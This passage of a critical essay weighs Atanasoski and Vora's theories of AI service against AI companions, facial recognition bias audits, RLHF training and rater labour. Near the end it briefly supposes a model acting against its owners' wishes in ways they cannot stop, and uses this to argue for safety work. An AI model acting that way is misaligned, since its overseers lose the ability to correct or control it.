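Atanasoski returned to the subject in "Feminist Technofutures: Contesting the Ethics and Politics of Sex Robots and AI", her chapter in the 2023 collection *Feminist AI*. Johnson places it among the collection's work on the "potentially queer technological future" of AI. Harrison, who also reviewed the collection, reports that Atanasoski turns to performance art and argues that "all AI is to a certain extent a performance". This argument fits Roxxxy, which may have been only a performance, and the weaker reading of the 2019 claim, because performers can change a script.

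In their 2026 essay, Vora and Atanasoski extend the argument to AI companions, which don't need a body. They describe the Friend pendant as offering closeness without reciprocity and companionship without social obligation, a description that would also fit a sex robot. In their view, the pendant differs because it turns its wearer's life into data that a company can use to recommend restaurants, encourage purchases or even influence moods.

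The pendant changes Atanasoski and Vora's theory more than they admit. Their theory is about how service makes people feel free, and the man with the sex robot was supposed to feel like a master. The person with the pendant is also served, but is raw material for the system too, and the company that owns the system gains most. The theory now has to explain why the customer is becoming less free.

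Their other example is Sky, a voice for OpenAI's assistant. The actor Scarlett Johansson had played an AI companion in the film *Her* and turned down OpenAI's request to use her voice. When the company released Sky in 2024, she called it "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI said it had used another actor, but soon withdrew the voice. Vora and Atanasoski focus less on whether OpenAI took Johansson's property than on why companies want such voices. They again argue that a feminine voice leads people to trust a system, even one that may not deserve it.

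Richardson told FiLiA about an earlier case in which Ricky Ma built a sex robot in Johansson's image without asking her. The Sky case went better for Johansson because she objected in public and OpenAI gave way. The individual rights that Atanasoski and Vora find so limited in *Humans* probably helped. Still, Johansson is famous, and the relevant law mainly protects people who make a living from their identity, so a woman whose former partner orders a doll with her face would have a much harder time.

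### Advertisements and users

Vora and Atanasoski write that AI products "capture" people's feelings, but their own account of one such product, Friend, suggests that it often failed to. In 2025 the company put up ten thousand posters in the New York subway, at a reported cost of about $1 million. Within days people had torn down or written on many of them, and one message read "AI is not your friend". Vora and Atanasoski reasonably see this as resistance, but it also shows that we can infer little about the public's response from an advertiser's intentions.

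Nguyen distinguishes the users whom designers imagine from the people who buy and use a product. We cannot tell from TrueCompanion's advertising whether an owner of Frigid Farrah would become bored, less lonely or more contemptuous of women.

Research on pornography gives reason not to guess at how sex robots affect behaviour. Danaher says that the many studies of pornography's effects on behaviour have conflicting results, and that researchers disagree about the strength and even the direction of the link. Sparrow suspects that sex robots will affect how men behave, but he concedes that this may be difficult to prove and rests his case on what the robots express. Atanasoski and Vora could do the same, but they would then have to give up the claim that sex robots help to keep the patriarchal household going, because that is a claim about effects.

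Richardson told FiLiA she planned to interview women whose partners had sex dolls, and she asked listeners to get in touch. Until then she had mostly anecdotes, such as accounts of doll owners who openly said they also paid for sex. Interviews with partners could uncover harms that no advertisement mentions. But women who answer an appeal from a campaigner against sex robots are more likely than others to have something bad to report, so their answers would not show how common the harm is. To find that out, researchers would need to follow people from before they buy a doll or an AI companion, compare them with similar people who don't buy one, and also talk to the people they live with.

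## Bias correction and value alignment

Facial recognition is Atanasoski's main example of a correction that could make things worse. She told Mackereth in 2021 that people had begun to speak of racial bias in the software because it recognised Black and brown faces less accurately than white ones. She said that calling the problem bias implies that the solution is greater accuracy, but a more accurate system might just improve the surveillance and policing of people whom the police already watch more than others. She also distrusted the word "bias" because it suggests that an unbiased technology would be neutral.

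This argument is easier to test than most of Atanasoski and Vora's claims about machines, because researchers have been measuring the errors for years.

### What the audits found

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that guessed whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. The photo collections normally used for such tests consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and classified skin types with a scale from dermatology. The systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, a gap that an average over all the faces would have mostly hidden.

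Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1% and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), Microsoft improved by balancing its training data.

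Police use face recognition software to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a miss). Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more misses.

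In a 2019 study, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tested facial recognition software on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasises instead that six suppliers' search software had no detectable differences in false matches, and points out that this would be impossible if bias were inherent in the technology.

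The software has since become much more accurate, but in many systems accuracy still differs greatly between groups. The Federation of American Scientists reports NIST results from March 2025 in which the best system wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Among the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

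False match rates can also differ widely between demographic groups when a system searches a database. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, searches for East Asian women produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, but that explains only a little of the difference. The rate for West African women was about 19 times higher than for European women, even though the database held fewer than half as many West African women.

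These figures are less precise than they look. NIST has fewer photographs of narrow groups such as elderly West African women, and wrong names on visa photographs can look like false matches. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading facial recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial difference in practice is a factor of about 1.5. He has an interest in a low figure, and NIST's photographs are much better than a typical still from a security camera, so nobody knows the true figure for police work.

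The Federation of American Scientists found that some companies had reduced the differences within two or three years of their first NIST test, while at others the relative gap stayed the same or grew. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the supplier Cognitec cut its false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024. People in Britain did not benefit because their government was still using an old version.

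NIST found that false matches vary much more between groups than misses do, which is awkward for Atanasoski's argument. Reducing misses helps the police find whoever they are looking for, which is the outcome she fears, but reducing false matches spares people who had nothing to do with the crime. Closing the racial gap would therefore mostly protect the innocent, although the police could trade some of that protection for fewer misses by lowering the match threshold.

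### Who gets searched

Suppose a city has two groups of equal size, A and B. In a year, the police run 10,000 searches on photographs of people from group A and 50,000 on photographs of people from group B. The software is worse at telling members of group B apart, and an engineer corrects this.

| | Searches | Wrong matches before correction | Wrong matches after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 10 (0.1%) |
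| Group B | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 50 (0.1%) |

The correction spares 450 people a wrong match. Most of them would never have heard about it, because a detective would have compared the two photographs and rejected the match. But if even one wrong match in a hundred led to an arrest, the correction would prevent four or five wrongful arrests a year. Preventing just one would make it hard to call the correction trivial. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

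Atanasoski is right about the inequality that remains after the software's bias is corrected. The police still search for people from group B five times as often, and members of group B get five times as many wrong matches. Even with better software, the police will also catch far more shoplifters from group B if people in both groups shoplift equally often.

Correction could also encourage the police to search more. At the corrected rate, 500,000 searches on group B would again produce 500 wrong matches. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this could happen, but has no figures on how often it does.

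The number of false matches depends on who is in the database as well as whom the police search for. In *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) estimates this number for a group by multiplying how many of its members the police search for, how often the software confuses two members, and how many members are in the database. In his invented example, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software confuses one pair in 100,000 in the smaller group and one in 10 million in the larger. A thousand searches on each group then produce 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger.

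If an engineer brought the smaller group's error rate down to one in 10 million, its false matches would fall from 200 to 2. The larger group would still have 8, four times as many, even though the police search for both groups equally often and the software is equally accurate for both. A mugshot database contains the people the police have arrested, so past policing can produce unequal errors even when the software treats both groups equally. This finding, from the people who run the accuracy tests, is the best support for Atanasoski's argument in the technical literature.

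The way people use facial recognition can make the inequality worse. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid installed it mainly in shops in non-white neighbourhoods, used poor photographs and hardly trained its staff, who confronted customers and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams after a match, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. Better software would have prevented some of these mistakes, but police could also have avoided arresting Williams by comparing his height with the victim's description.

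None of this is a reason to want less accurate software. If the police search for group B too often, the obvious remedy is to restrict the searches. Maryland allows them only for certain serious crimes, Montana and Utah require a warrant, and San Francisco and Boston have banned police use. A city can also allow some uses and ban others. Police in New Delhi used facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and somebody who opposes its use against shoplifters could still support that. Judging each use separately would fit Atanasoski's view that we should judge technologies by the relations they encourage.

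Correcting bias could get in the way of such restrictions. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, argue that "debiasing" a dataset can create the illusion of a solved problem and discourage people from looking for the causes. That may happen inside companies, where a better score is easy to report. But it evidently did not stop San Francisco and Boston, which passed their bans after *Gender Shades* and while companies were improving their products. Opponents of the technology could cite the evidence of bias.

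### Training on human judgements

Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values. It covers much more than bias, since a chatbot that treated all groups equally could still help someone make a biological weapon. Atanasoski and Vora do not discuss alignment in the 2021 interview or the 2026 essay, so applying their theory to it means inferring from what they say about bias, service and hidden work.

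A common method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly like this:

1. A company trains a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The model can then continue almost any text, including an insult or a recipe for poison.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the company trains the model to imitate them.
3. The model produces several answers to the same request. People choose the ones they prefer, following the company's written instructions.
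4. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
5. The company adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model in step 2.

In step 4, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is usually 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if the first answer scores one point higher.

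The formula gives each answer a single score, so it treats disagreement between raters as random error. Suppose a user asks who should stay at home with a sick child, and 70% of raters prefer an answer that assumes the mother will. That answer gets a score about 0.85 higher than its rival. Step 5 then pushes the chatbot towards the higher score, and the chatbot may end up giving the majority's answer nearly every time instead of 70% of the time. This can happen even if nobody at the company has sexist intentions.

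### Whose values, and whose work

The raters can be a small group. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a predecessor of ChatGPT with about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another nearly three-quarters of the time. The paper acknowledges that the contractors did not represent all the model's users.

Hiring more varied raters is like balancing a set of photographs, and it has similar limits. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the answers of 21 leading models. Varied raters do not help much if all the answers they can choose from are alike, so the researchers generated more varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. This is an improvement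 on asking 40 contractors. But a company still decides which questions to ask, how to combine the replies and whether to use them, and Atanasoski would presumably call the exercise corrective.

Companies also use AI models to do some of the rating, following principles that people wrote. This can spare human raters some unpleasant work. It may also give the few people who write the principles more influence on the chatbot's values than thousands of raters had.

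The work of labelling data is closer to Atanasoski and Vora's usual subject. They list it among the things that customers fail to notice when a machine appears to act by itself. In *Exploiting the Margin*, Colón Vargas (2024) collects reports by journalists and researchers on the people who do this work. The reports describe labellers who earned as little as $1.77 per task, and workers in Kenya who had to make split-second decisions about disturbing material under constant surveillance. Some workers suffered lasting psychological harm from work that was meant to make AI safer for others. Colón Vargas applies the engineers' term to their employers, writing that putting technology and profit before dignity shows "a fundamental misalignment of values".

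This evidence supports the theory of surrogates fairly well. A user gets a polite chatbot because somebody else read the abuse, and the user never meets that person. But the evidence is a set of bad cases, so we cannot infer from it what raters typically earn. A rate of $1.77 per task could be a good wage or a terrible one, depending on how long the task takes. Colón Vargas also discusses content moderators, delivery drivers and Uber drivers together with data labellers, and most of those people do not rate a chatbot's answers. AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge specialist answers, and few people would call these raters an underclass, though they are just as invisible to the user.

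Better pay, shorter shifts and proper psychological care would also be corrections, because the same companies would still own the models. These changes would matter a great deal to a worker in Nairobi, much as the corrected software matters to the 450 people in group B.

The theory might also apply to the chatbot's character. Atanasoski told Mackereth that Siri and Alexa follow an ideal of the assistant that comes from the women who worked in secretarial pools. Human feedback rewards what raters like, which may well be an assistant that is patient, agreeable and always available. Alignment could plausibly perfect the friendly manner of the servant that Atanasoski and Vora criticise, but companies also train chatbots to refuse some requests. A chatbot that refuses to help a man write threats to his former wife serves him less well because it is better aligned with most people's values.

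### Help for whom

Schnepf comes closest to connecting *Surrogate Humanity* with alignment, though the review uses the terms "ethical AI" and "cooperative AI". It begins with the literary scholar Wai Chee Dimock, who asked in 2020 how we can create algorithms that "help rather than destroy us". Dimock hoped that literary scholars might work with engineers on this, as some were doing at Stanford. Schnepf calls the choice between help and destruction "a false opposition", arguing that helpful robots would reproduce exploitative work and that scholars who lent their expertise would help supply servants to people who are already well served.

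Schnepf is right that "help" leaves out who does the helping, and "us" is just as vague. Schnepf quotes the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's remark that people can present a military drone as humanitarian because it saves "our lives", meaning the lives of soldiers who no longer have to fly. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that always did what its commander intended would be aligned with the commander, but that wouldn't make it good for the people underneath it. Any sensible account of alignment therefore has to specify whose intentions count and what the system may do to everybody else.

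But it does not follow that the opposition is false. An AI that helps some people at the expense of badly paid workers is unjust, and one that kills both the customers and the workers is much worse. Anyone who objects to the first has strong reason to prevent the second.

People who work on severe risks can say the same about feminist AI. A feminist cooperative that owned its computers and paid its raters well would still need to make sure that its model did not help anyone start an epidemic and did not act against the cooperative's wishes in ways the cooperative could not stop. So would a socialist government. Preventing such harm matters under any economic order, whether or not the AI is feminist. Atanasoski and Vora's claim, on either reading, is about whether an AI can be feminist, so it gives no reason to neglect the AI's safety.

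Birhane and colleagues raise a more practical objection. They worry that abstract speculation, for example about threats from superintelligence, will draw attention away from harm to actual people. They read and classified 526 papers from the two leading AI ethics conferences and found that even there, most dealt only shallowly with the groups that AI harms. The worry is reasonable, but it is about how to divide limited money and researchers, and some work addresses both speculative threats and present harm. Testing a system before it is deployed, for instance, can reveal dangerous abilities as well as a high rate of false matches for elderly West African women.
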